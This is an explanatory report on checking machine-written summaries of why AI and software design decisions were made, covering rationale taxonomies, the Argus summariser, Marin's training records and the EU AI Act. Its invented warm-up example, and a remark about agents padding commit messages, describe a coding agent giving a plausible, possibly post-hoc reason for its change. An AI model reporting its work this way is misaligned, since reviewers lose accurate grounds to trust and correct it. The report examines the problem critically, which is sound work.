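# Machine-written summaries of why AI design decisions were made, and how to check them

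## What a rationale summary is and what it can be faithful to

A design decision is a choice between ways of building something, such as which database to use, which data to train a model on or how long to let an experiment run. The design rationale is the set of reasons for that choice. It covers what the builders wanted, why they needed it, what limited them, which other options they weighed and why they settled on one. Engineers have had systematic ways of recording these reasons since 1970, when W. R. Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a notation that breaks a design discussion into issues, positions and arguments. But developers mostly record their reasons informally and inconsistently, scattered across whatever they happen to be writing at the time, according to *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026).

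All of that writing together is the development record. In software, its basic unit is the commit, a saved set of changes to the code with a short message attached. A pull request is a proposal to merge such changes into the shared code, with a description for the colleagues who will review it. The record also includes issues (bug reports and feature requests), review comments, experiment logs and chats. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to read files, edit them, run programs and act on the results. Coding agents have added a new kind of document to the record, the session transcript, which is the full log of an agent's work, with every instruction, message, command and output. The transcript may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts.

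A rationale summary condenses the record of a design decision into a few sentences on why it came out as it did. Language models now write such summaries, often for a developer who wasn't there when the decision was made. She wants a summary because she has no time to go through the record, which also makes it hard for her to notice mistakes in the summary.

Models increasingly make the decisions too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts lines merged to production that the company's tooling could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 above 90%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds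 monthly employee costs*. The filing doesn't define a contribution, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the number rests on internal data that no third party has verified. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Elsewhere the share is lower, and it depends heavily on what is counted. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). But two Harvard researchers with data from over 700 companies traced only 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) to agents as of March, according to UA.News'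 *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. So one family of models can make a decision, write the record of it and later summarise that record, while the engineer who approved the change may never have known why the agent made it.

### The parts of a rationale

*Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan and Servant, 2019) found that developers mean as many as 15 different things when they ask why code was written a certain way. The study covered the maintenance of ordinary software, not AI development, but later work on machine-written rationales has adopted its list.

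Al Safwan and Servant asked 20 developers to recall real occasions when they had looked for the reasons behind a commit, and then to break "rationale" into parts. They then showed each developer a draft list of nine parts from the research literature to cut or extend. After merging near-duplicate answers, they had 15 components in four groups: the objective of a change, its design, its execution and its evaluation. Another 24 developers answered a survey on how often they need, find and record each component. The researchers kept every component that at least one participant named, even if others had removed it. Three of the 20 had removed alternatives, one of them arguing that nobody actually implements an alternative. The taxonomy is best read as an inventory of what people look for when they ask why a change was made, since nobody in the study was trying to define what a reason is.

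Sun and colleagues then looked for the components on this list in the issues, pull requests, reviews, code comments and commit messages connected with 63 commits in five open-source Java projects, and labelled each sentence with the components it expressed. They had first dropped six components, five because version-control software records them more or less automatically (who made the change, when, where, what it altered and the details of the implementation), and the sixth, benefits, because it overlapped too much with need for the annotators to tell them apart. They found seven of the remaining nine. The table gives the six components that matter most for a design decision, with the counts from Sun and colleagues and the example that Al Safwan and Servant used, a change that lets customers sort a product list by price.

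| Component | The question behind it | Example answer | Commits with it, of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What did the developer want to achieve? | Sorting the list by price | 61 |
| Need | Why did anyone need that? | A user asked for it | 34 |
| Constraints | What limited the choice? | The code has to run on devices with little memory | 0 |
| Alternatives | What else could the developer have done? | Bucket sort, ruled out because the highest price is unknown beforehand | 9 |
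| Selected alternative | Why this option and not another? | Heap sort saves memory and has a predictable speed | 4 |
| Side effects | What else does the change bring about? | It may break existing code and slow down maintenance | 2 |

The numbers drop steeply after the first row. The record nearly always contains a goal, which is often little more than a description of the change ("sort by price"). But for 29 of the 63 commits, Sun and colleagues found no statement of why anyone needed the change, and for most commits they found nothing about the choice between options. In the survey, developers also reported that the components they recorded least often were alternatives, the reason for the selected alternative, constraints and the maturity of the code. *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant), the longer journal version of the study, also lists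 constraints among the hardest components to find.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the sample is small and Sun and colleagues had filtered out very large commits and those that bundled unrelated changes. Their coding rules also put statements about why a developer implemented something in a particular way under need, while Al Safwan and Servant could have counted them under the selected alternative, so the count of four is probably too low. These limitations are less likely to explain the zero for constraints. If a language model writes a fluent sentence about the constraints behind one of these commits, the content of that sentence did not come from the documents that Sun and colleagues read.

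### One decision, three summaries

In an invented case that shows what can go wrong, a team is training a language model. At each training step, a number called the learning rate sets how far the model's parameters move. Teams usually start with a very small learning rate and raise it gradually over a warm-up period, because large early moves can make the loss (the measure of the model's error) rise sharply.

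A coding agent on this team lengthens the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps. According to its session transcript, the agent first tried to start the run with 500, an automated configuration check rejected that value, and the agent then entered 2,000, which passed. In the pull request the agent wrote that the change prevents early loss spikes. A month later a colleague wants to know why the warm-up is so long, and three language models each give her a summary:

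- "An ablation showed lower final loss." (An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one element to measure its effect. Nobody on the team ever ran one on the warm-up.)
- "To prevent loss spikes."
- "The agent raised the value after a configuration check rejected 500 steps. In the pull request it wrote that the change prevents early loss spikes."

One might want three separate properties in a rationale summary. It is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true. It is *faithful to the record* if the development record supports every claim in it and the summary omits nothing that would change a reader's understanding of the decision. It is *faithful to the decision* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

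All three summaries are plausible. The one about the ablation may be the most plausible, because machine-learning engineers hope to see design decisions backed by controlled experiments, but it is false. The experiment logs contain no evidence of the ablation, which never took place and so could not have influenced the agent. This kind of error is serious, but reviewers can catch it by checking the logs.

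"To prevent loss spikes" is harder to judge, because the same words can be faithful or unfaithful depending on how much of the record the reader has. It is a perfect summary of the pull request alone, but it is unfaithful to the pull request and transcript together because it leaves out the failed check, which any reader would want to know about.

The order of events suggests that the explanation in the pull request is not faithful to the decision. It seems that the check forced the change and the agent came up with the loss spikes afterwards. That would make them a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason made up after a decision to justify it and presented as its cause. But the transcript doesn't prove this. The check explains why the agent abandoned 500, but not why it went to 2,000 when 1,000 might also have passed. A worry about loss spikes could have influenced that choice. Whoever wrote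 the check may also have done so because short warm-ups had caused spikes in the past. In that case the pull request gives a real reason for the rule, but the agent may not have known about those spikes.

The summary with both facts is consistent with the record, partly because it claims less. It reports the failed check and the stated reason without saying which one led the agent to its decision. This will disappoint a reader who asked for *the* reason, but she now knows the question is open. She could rerun the agent from the same point without the check to see whether it still lengthens the warm-up.

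In the taxonomy, the failed check is a constraint, the component that Sun and colleagues could not find. They studied commits from 2021 and earlier, before coding agents left transcripts. An agent's log includes failed attempts that a human developer would seldom have written down, so the record may now contain reasons that it used to lack. A summariser that reads only the pull request will still miss them.

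### Why a convincing summary proves little

Research on explaining language-processing models has an established distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This is a special case of faithfulness to the decision, in which the decision is a model's output. Researchers in automatic summarisation instead call a summary faithful if the source text supports it. A tool for writing rationale summaries can therefore score highly for "faithfulness" without anyone having tested whether the reasons it gives were the real ones.

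Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their definition that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning; if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led a model to its answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones because the sensible-looking highlights go with the right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

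A survey in which developers call a rationale summary clear and helpful is likewise good evidence that the summary is useful, but no evidence that the warm-up changed for the reason given. Reference answers written by experts have a similar limit. Jacovi and Goldberg reject them as a test of faithfulness because they reflect people's ideas of how the model *should* have reasoned. If annotators write a reference summary from the pull request, a match shows only that the machine-written summary captured the pull request, not that it gives the real reason for the change.

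Their ban doesn't apply to faithfulness to the record, because a careful reader can settle that by comparing the summary with the record. Checking the other kind of faithfulness requires an experiment, or at least evidence that doesn't come from the explanation itself.

Language models widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies both terms to models' explanations of their own answers, including chains of thought. It attributes the plausibility of these explanations to training on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, neither of which guarantees that an explanation matches what happened inside the model, and it reviews experiments in which the two did not match. When a model writes a pull request, readers should expect a convincing reason whether or not it is faithful, so the fact that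 it is convincing is almost no evidence of faithfulness.

A summary can be useful without being wholly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn": an explanation is an approximation that always loses something, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use, though they leave others to work out how to measure this. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree suits design decisions, which often have more than one cause. If the check made the agent drop 500 and concern about loss spikes made it choose 2,000 over 1,000, then "to prevent loss spikes" is partly faithful to the decision. That explanation might be enough for a newcomer who wants to know what warm-up is for, but it would mislead an engineer who is thinking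 of deleting the check.

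## Gathering the record of a decision

Anyone who writes or judges a rationale summary must first find what people and agents wrote about the decision, which takes longer than one might expect. Sun and colleagues spent about 83 person-hours, more than an hour per commit, labelling the documents behind their 63 commits and writing reference summaries. Collecting the documents took additional time.

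### Where developers leave their reasons

One of these commits removed support for ALPN from OkHttp, a Java library for making web requests. (ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use.) The rationale is spread across the commit message, a code comment and two issues. The message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives only the goal. In the changed file, a developer had commented that Android 4.4 has a concurrency bug. According to the issues, a function in Android's encryption code was unsafe when several threads called it at once, which could crash the program, and the developers had considered workarounds to use until a permanent fix became widely available.

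The rest of the sample looks similar. The table shows the number of sentences in which Sun and colleagues found each component, by type of document. The last row combines three kinds of comments in source code.

| Source | Documents with any rationale | Goal | Need | Alternatives | Selected alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 61 of 63 | 68 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull requests | 42 of 49 | 61 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
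| Issues | 18 of 24 | 7 | 39 | 12 | 1 |
| Code reviews | 2 of 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Comments in the code | 12 of 141 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Commit messages are a good source of goals and a poor source of everything else. For 24 of the 34 commits with a documented need, the need appeared only outside the commit message, and nobody mentioned an alternative in a commit message at all. Code reviews seldom contain any rationale, so it's tempting to skip them, but they account for three of the six sentences on why developers chose one option over another. (Six sentences is a tiny sample, of course.)

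Issues are the best source of needs but also the most tedious to read. The issues that contained rationale averaged 36 sentences, only about a fifth of which expressed any. Commit messages averaged fewer than two sentences, nearly all of which expressed rationale.

Finding the right documents is difficult. Sun and colleagues searched commit messages for issue and pull request numbers, queried GitHub for discussions that mentioned each commit, and followed the cross-references. They found 114 issues and pull requests, but 41 of these were mainly about some other change. A summariser that takes a reason from one of those 41 will quote it accurately but attach it to the wrong decision. The researchers kept such documents when testing Argus, their own summariser, because a working tool would retrieve them too.

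Sun and colleagues did not search mailing lists, chats or meeting transcripts, which the five projects either lacked or didn't publish consistently. Developers may well have discussed constraints there, which would help explain why the researchers found none. A team documenting its own decisions has access to its chats and should include them.

### Public records of building a language model

Many decisions in AI development concern training runs. The essay *A Research Notebook Your Coding Agent Can Use* observes that the tools for tracking these runs are good at metrics and settings, but that a project also needs the reasons. A tracker will show that a setting changed at a certain step, but somebody has to write down why.

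Few developers publish such notes. Meta did so in 2022, when it released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Marin, a more recent example, is an open project to build language models that records all its experiments as GitHub issues. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links issues to run reports and often adds a one-line conclusion. Some of the reports begin with the decision they are meant to settle. *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B*, for instance, opens by explaining that the team wanted to decide whether to default to z-loss, a stabilising term in training.

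The one-line conclusions need context. The conclusion about tokenizers, which split text into units for the model, is that Llama 3's is "the best", but only Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model explains that this means better than two others on one measure, bits per byte. The index also omits experiments without a run or a report, so it won't include options that the team rejected without trying.

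Marin's retrospective on its 32B model shows how much such a record can hold. In 2025 the team trained Marin 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, largely by scaling up its 8B recipe. According to the retrospective, the loss spiked far more often than it had in the smaller model. The team noticed that spikes tended to follow steps with large gradients (the gradient determines how each step corrects the parameters), so at around step 56,400 it lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2. When that didn't work, it began clipping unusually large parameter updates at around step 72,200. It also added a rule for skipping suspicious updates, following a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini.

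By step 80,000 the loss spikes had become unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer's internal state and restarted, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then tried a different optimizer, Muon, which also failed after a promising start. Finally, they added QK-Norm, which limits the size of the vectors compared in the model's attention mechanism, and continued training from the step-80,000 weights. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens of training text, and stopped spiking.

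The retrospective also explains the choice. Google DeepMind and the developers of OLMo, another open model, had reported that QK-Norm protects large models against spikes. The Marin team hadn't used it from the start because its 8B model and a trial run at 70B had both been stable without it, reasoning the team now calls "hubris". So the record has a goal, a need, several alternatives with the reason each one failed, a reason for the selected alternative and a side effect. Only the constraint is vague. The retrospective states that stabilising the model without changing its architecture wasn't feasible "under our constraints", but doesn't specify them.

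Marin's separate report on the spikes, which the team created in June and last edited in October, adds part of the constraint, which is that the team refuses on principle to discard computation by restarting from scratch. But the report differs from the retrospective in several details. It gives the recovery as about 6.5 billion tokens and lists a 22B and a 70B trial as the earlier runs that had gone smoothly. It describes the trigger as a single bad spike after which the loss never returned to its old level. The author admits to not knowing why, whereas the retrospective attributes the problem to the attention mechanism.

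The discrepancies over tokens and trial runs hardly matter, though a summary should attribute such details to one account or the other rather than blend them. The difference over the cause matters more, because the retrospective's diagnosis comes from people who knew that the fix had worked. The report suggests that the team was less sure beforehand, since they reckoned that in the worst case the run would blow up and they would throw it out. A rationale summary should describe what the team believed when it made the decision, so documents from before the outcome deserve more weight. A reader could look for these in the GitHub issues, which the retrospective links for each phase.

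Other accounts exist outside the project's own pages. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) has a condensed version that refers readers to the retrospective. The blog post *qk norm* relays the story from a Twitter thread by David Hall of Stanford, so some of the record is on a platform the project doesn't control.

Two smaller changes in the same run would be easy to explain wrongly. At step 18,500 the team reduced the batch size, the number of text sequences per training step, from 8,192 to 7,680. The team had just gone from four groups of processors to three and needed a number divisible by three, but a machine-learning engineer might guess that the change was meant to improve training. Then, between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000, the clipping of large updates was off because somebody had disabled it by accident. A model that has to give a reason for that change may supply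 a purpose that didn't exist.

Agents now keep some of these records. According to a copy of Marin's instructions on a third-party website, coding agents should start each project by opening a logbook with the motivation, the initial hypotheses and the evidence that would be enough to stop. The same site lists a scheduled agent task for the short summaries at the top of experiment issues. If the copies are accurate, someone who summarises these issues may be working partly from machine-written summaries, and should check them against the runs.

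### Why developers change an agent's instructions

The developers of a coding agent decide which instructions, tool descriptions and facts about the environment the agent adds to a user's request before passing it to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) call these additions the instruction stack. They intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model, then looked for the reasons behind the changes between releases. For the four open-source agents, they could link 1,345 of 1,393 releases to a commit. The fifth, Claude Code, has a private repository, so they could see what changed but not trace why.

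The commit a release was built from isn't necessarily the one that changed the instructions. A developer can also change what the model reads by editing one line that selects a different prompt file, without editing either file. So the researchers had a coding agent search the source code and its history for the responsible commits, and a program confirmed that each commit fell between the two releases. Human reviewers checked 798 of the resulting links between changes and commits and found 795 correct. The researchers grouped the commits into 496 units, one for each pull request or stand-alone commit, and had a language model label the motives stated in each unit's messages, descriptions, reviews and issues. The model had to support every motive with a quotation, and a program compared each quotation with the source.

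Somebody had written down a reason in 90% of the units. In 48% of the units, the reason explained the change to the instructions. In another 42%, it explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. Pull requests were again valuable, as 7% of them gave no reason, compared with 38% of the stand-alone commits.

Summarisers should be cautious about attributing a change to safety, even when that seems the natural reason. Of the 24 units that changed the instructions about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations and gave a reason, two cited safety and 13 cited the model's behaviour. The developers may still have had safety in mind, since Paixão and colleagues coded only written motives and warn that these can omit or misrepresent the real ones.

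Their captures also show that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text into messages labelled as the user's, and sometimes insert a reply that the model never wrote. A careless summary of a session transcript could therefore credit the user with a wish that came from the vendor. The reason for a decision may also be in the instruction stack, which users generally don't see. For example, in 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases, the instructions forbade code comments unless someone asked for them. A reader who wonders why the code has so few comments may not find the reason in the repository.

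### Recording reasons when the decision is made

Much of this searching would be unnecessary if people and agents wrote down their reasons as they made decisions. In 2011, Michael Nygard popularised the architecture decision record, a short document that typically has a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, points out that teams write these records for large choices, such as which database to use, but not for the far more numerous small ones. The records are also separate files, which go out of date unless somebody maintains them. Government agencies and companies have adopted the format, presumably because they find it useful, but adoption isn't evidence that the recorded reasons are accurate. The four headings also don't include one for rejected alternatives.

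Lore, Stetsenko's own proposal, puts the reasons in the commit message. Below the usual text, the author adds labelled lines for constraints, rejected alternatives with the reason for each rejection, confidence, what the author tested and didn't test, and warnings for whoever changes the code next. In Stetsenko's example, a developer fixes a login problem and records that a timed background refresh was rejected because it could cause a race condition, an error that depends on the order of events. Sun and colleagues rarely or never found these components. The format needs only git, the standard version-control software, and every line is optional.

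Stetsenko expects this to take little effort because agents already have the context when they commit, so people would only have to review what an agent writes. He concedes that reviewers may approve poor entries and that a structured format makes trust "auditable" but doesn't create it. The agent in the warm-up example could have filled in "Constraint: must avoid early loss spikes" as easily as it wrote its pull request. Stetsenko also sees an advantage in the message staying attached to the code change permanently, but a made-up reason would stay attached too.

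Nobody has yet evaluated Lore. Stetsenko proposes to compare two teams over six months on measures such as how often agents complete their tasks and how often they suggest an approach the team has already rejected. This would be a good test of whether Lore is useful, but it would not test whether its records are faithful to the decision.

The system described in *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the agent's own account. A model writes a program, runs tests on it and repairs what fails. For every snippet of code that a repair changes, a database stores the failed test, the error message and the model's explanation. The error message comes directly from the test run, not through the model. A record like this would have preserved the failed configuration check whether or not the agent mentioned it.

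The evaluation covered 30 small programming tasks. In the better of two set-ups, an average of 30% of a program's snippets had a link to a failed test, and the database took up about 54 kilobytes. Alssadi and colleagues measured coverage and storage but did not check whether the model's explanations were true. They acknowledge that a link can be uninformative, for example when a repair only changes the formatting of a line. A model had also written the tests, and some of them expected the wrong answer. When such a test led to a change, the database still gives the right cause, even though the change was a mistake. The largest gap is the first draft, where a model makes its main choices of algorithm and structure, because no test has failed yet and there is nothing to store.

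The most complete option is to keep the whole session transcript. According to Stetsenko, the tool git-ai links each line that an agent wrote to the agent, the model and the original conversation. *AI Researcher Hub* describes a similar system for research projects, which automatically captures tool calls, file changes and commits. It also stores each decision ("chose A over B, because…") as a separate event that others can comment on. The developers call the system an experiment, and Stetsenko cites no evaluation of git-ai.

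Transcripts are easy to record but take a long time to read. Stetsenko notes that the conversation behind one feature can run to thousands of tokens, while the same commit in Lore has a dozen labelled lines, and he recommends the short version for agents that can read only a limited amount at once. The short version is reasonable for everyday use, but it is itself a rationale summary, usually written by the agent that made the decision. Nobody can check it without the transcript, so a team that can afford the storage should keep both.

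### What to keep for a re-run

Running the warm-up agent again without the configuration check would be a counterfactual re-run, in which one thing changes and everything else stays the same. That requires:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the exact release of the agent software, with the instructions and tool descriptions it sent to the model
- the user's prompt and any instruction files in the repository
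- every tool output up to the decision, in order
- the state of the repository, including uncommitted changes
- the data and cached files that the agent or the training run used

Paixão and colleagues recommend that researchers report the agent release, the model configuration, the repository's guidance and the enabled capabilities, and archive the instruction stack where they can. The agent's name isn't enough, because in their data the instructions or tools changed in 29% of updates from one release to the next. Release 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, which cut the first request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, and the next release restored the descriptions a day later. Someone who repeats a session with the wrong one of these releases will be testing an agent with different instructions.

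The last item on the list is easy to forget. Marin's team had corrected its code to exclude a file of test questions from GSM8k, a mathematics benchmark, but its computing cluster still had a cached copy of the data that included the file, so the model trained on the test questions. Anyone reconstructing that run from the corrected code would have got a different dataset.

These materials also disappear. One researcher collecting agent sessions lost transcripts because a default setting deleted them after 30 days. A company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. A team that may want to explain a decision next year has to change its deletion settings now, and run any experiment that needs the original model while it is still available.

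### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to write technical documentation that covers "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The phrase appears in two annexes that apply to different companies.

Annex XI applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers have had to comply since August 2025, except for models already on the market by then, for which they have until August 2027. They must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but do not have to publish it.

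Annex IV applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. These providers must also document the trade-offs they made to meet the Act's technical requirements, finish the documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it for ten years afterwards. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

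Neither annex requires session transcripts, or evidence that the documented rationale was the actual reason for the decision. Their wording would allow a provider to have a language model write the rationale just before launch. The Act also exempts general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence from Annex XI unless they pose a systemic risk, so Marin probably has no duty to document its reasons, although it has published them in detail.

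## Extracting the stated reasons and summarising them

The next step is to find the sentences in the record that give reasons and condense them. This is rationale recovery, and every reason in the summary has to come from something a person or an agent wrote. Argus, the summariser that Sun and colleagues built and tested on their 63 commits, is a good example. They tried it only on Java projects, so its accuracy on experiment logs or agents' transcripts is unknown, but recovering reasons from those would take much the same steps.

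### How Argus turns documents into a summary

Argus starts from a single commit and works in three stages:

1. A program collects the commit message, the code change, the comments in the changed code, and any linked issues, pull requests and reviews. It splits the text into sentences and gives each one an identifier and a source.
2. A language model labels each sentence as goal, need, alternatives or none. A sentence can have more than one label.
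3. The model receives the labelled sentences together with the code change, and writes a separate summary for each component.

Argus ignores the other components in the taxonomy, such as constraints and the reason for the selected alternative, because Sun and colleagues had found too few examples of them.

The labelling prompt contains definitions, the code change and two example commits that people had already labelled, with an explanation of each label. One explanation is that a sentence about what a new function does is a goal but not a need, because it gives no reason for wanting the function. In tests during development, adding examples alone hardly improved the labels, while adding the explanations raised the share of correct labels from 62% to 72%. The model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so Argus runs the labelling three times and keeps the result that at least two runs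 produce.

One of the commits changed Retrofit, a Java library for web requests. The commit message, "Ability to add HTTP status code to Response.success", gives the goal. In the pull request, a developer explained that tests could then check how a program handles successful responses other than the standard one, such as 204 No Content. Argus correctly reported the goal from the commit message and the need from the pull request.

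Argus labels the relevant sentences before summarising them. Sun and colleagues argue that most of the text in the documents is irrelevant and may distract the model, and they cite earlier work in which models did better on complex tasks that researchers had split into parts. But they never compared Argus with a single prompt that does both steps, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A better argument for two steps is that a person can inspect the labels. If the summary gives a strange reason, she can look up the sentences behind it and see whether the labelling or the writing went wrong.

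Argus links a summary only to a group of sentences, so the reader still has to work out which sentence supports which claim. The model is also given the code change, so it can add details that are not in the labelled sentences. For example, the Retrofit summary mentions a "deserialized body", which appears in neither the commit message nor the developer's comment and presumably came from the code or its documentation. That detail is harmless, but the model could add an invented reason in the same way.

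### How accurate the labels and summaries were

Sun and colleagues used 13 commits to develop the prompts and kept the other 50 for testing. On the test commits, Argus found 164 of the 176 labels that human annotators had assigned, a recall of 93.2%. It also assigned 155 wrong labels, for a precision of only 51.4%. Precision had been 72% on the development commits, so the prompts evidently suited those commits better than new ones.

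Two researchers then compared Argus's summaries with reference summaries that people had written from the hand-labelled sentences. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coverage (5 if it contained everything in the reference) and on extra information (5 if it added nothing). The last column of the table gives the number of commits for which Argus summarised a component that the annotators had not found.

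| Component | Test commits that had it | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Extra information (5 = none) | Summaries with nothing to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 48 | 76.6% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2 of 2 commits |
| Need | 25 | 39.2% | 91.1% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 9 of 25 |
| Alternatives | 5 | 15.4% | 80.0% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 of 45 |

Only five test commits contained any alternatives, in ten sentences total, so one more miss would have lowered recall from 80% to 70%. That makes the recall figure weak evidence of how well Argus finds alternatives. There is stronger evidence that Argus applies the label too often, since it did so wrongly 44 times.

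The low ratings for need and alternatives are largely due to the summaries in the last column, which automatically received a 1 on both scales. Without them, average coverage would be about 4.4 instead of 3.5 for need, and about 4 instead of 2.1 for alternatives (a rough calculation from the published averages). So Argus usually reports a reason when the record contains one. Its main weakness is that it often fails to detect that a reason is missing.

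### What low precision does to a summary

Sun and colleagues deliberately accepted low precision because a sentence that the labelling step misses never reaches the writing step, whereas the model or a developer can ignore an irrelevant one. This trade-off is reasonable if somebody reviews the labels. But someone who reads only the finished summary never sees the labels, and the model often failed to discard the irrelevant sentences. Sun and colleagues conclude that better summaries of needs and alternatives will require more precise labels.

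Some of the mistakes would seriously mislead a reader. In a discussion about Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications, a developer suggested keeping a setting and adding a note to the documentation. Argus labelled this an alternative, although the team did exactly that. A summary based on that label would list the chosen option among the rejected ones. Another Spring Boot commit removed an unnecessary package to tidy the code, but Argus labelled a complaint about missing log messages as the need for the change. For the OkHttp commit that dropped ALPN, Argus labelled a workaround an alternative, even though a later commenter pointed out that the app already used it.

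All of these sentences are in the record, so a reader who follows a link to the source will find the words she expects. To spot the mistake, she also has to read the surrounding discussion and the code change.

Judging sentences one at a time also causes omissions. One Spring Boot change let developers configure their metrics through settings. The reason is clear only when two sentences are read together, a short feature request and a recommendation to let application developers decide which statistics they want. Argus missed it, even though the prompt included an instruction not to label sentences in isolation.

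Documents about the wrong change supplied 390 of the 2,280 sentences in the test, but only 12 of the 311 sentences that Argus selected as rationale. Nearly all the false reasons therefore came from documents about the right change, and better retrieval would not have removed them.

Newer models didn't help either. Sun and colleagues developed Argus with OpenAI's o4-mini. When they ran the same labelling prompt on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, precision fell to 42.3% and 29.4%, while recall stayed about the same. They suggest that stronger models may read reasons into sentences that don't state any. But the prompt was also written for o4-mini. With a prompt adapted to each model, GPT-5.2 reached 52.4%, about level with o4-mini, while Gemini 3 Flash reached only 32.9%. This suggests that the original prompt was responsible for most of GPT-5.2's lower precision. When all three models wrote summaries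 from the same labelled sentences, the ratings were almost identical, so labelling is the more useful step to test when choosing a model.

Twelve Java programmers also judged the summaries for 18 of the test commits. In 29 of 35 ratings they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change, and in 30 that it could save effort. However, they saw only the commit message, the code change and the summary, not the issues and pull requests, so they generally couldn't tell whether a stated need was faithful to the record. The study also had no comparison group without summaries. Three participants asked for links to the sources, and one of them wrote that "the tool should cite where its information comes from" to guard against hallucinations. Argus already stores the links, but the version the participants used didn't show them.

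### Other tools that look for reasons

Earlier tools mostly worked with one type of document. *A Novel Approach for Automated Design Information Mining from Issue Logs* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRMiner, which extracts proposed solutions and the arguments for and against them from Jira, a popular issue tracker. One language model picks out sentences about the design, using clues such as a sentence's position in the discussion and whether it contains words like "but" or "therefore". A second model identifies pairs of sentences that belong together, such as a solution and an argument about it. Fixed rules then assemble the pairs into complete rationales. Unlike Argus, DRMiner records which argument concerns which solution.

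DRMiner had a precision of 50% and a recall of 94%, similar to Argus's. Zhao and colleagues defend this balance on similar grounds, arguing that finding a rationale in a long discussion is harder than checking one. GPT-4 had a precision of 100% and a recall of 69%. Zhao and colleagues rank DRMiner higher on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with 0.65 against 0.61. But the standard formula, which they say they use, gives GPT-4 a score of 0.82, so the ranking is doubtful. The test set had only three issues, and a rationale counted as correct if a single sentence of its solution matched the reference, even if all its arguments were wrong.

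Zhao and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the extracted rationales to help it write 61 code fixes, and the number that exactly matched the developers' own fixes rose from 1 to 19. The rationales include descriptions of the solution, though, which would help GPT-4 whether or not the arguments were the real reasons for choosing that solution.

CoMRAT (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) analyses only commit messages. It labels each sentence as a decision, a rationale, both or neither, and calculates the share that contain rationale. It warns the developer if the share is below one half, though this threshold is provisional. In a trial with five graduate students, all agreed that the tool encourages people to add reasons. However, it can't distinguish true reasons from invented ones, so a coding agent could avoid the warning by padding its commit messages with plausible explanations.

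How much rationale a tool can recover from commit messages depends on the project. CoMRAT found rationale in 85% to 99% of commits in five parts of the Linux kernel, whose developers encourage each other to explain their changes. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for statements of what changed and why in 63,533 commits from other projects. Its figures imply that only about 6% of the messages contained both. The two studies define a reason differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

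Related tools write new commit messages. Most read only the code change, and *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that models working this way describe what changed better than why. *Only diff is Not Enough* (2024) introduced OMG, which lets GPT-4 retrieve more context as it works. According to Sun and colleagues, this context includes issues, pull requests and summaries of the affected code. OMG can therefore recover a documented reason, but it puts everything into a single message, whereas Argus produces separate components linked to source sentences.

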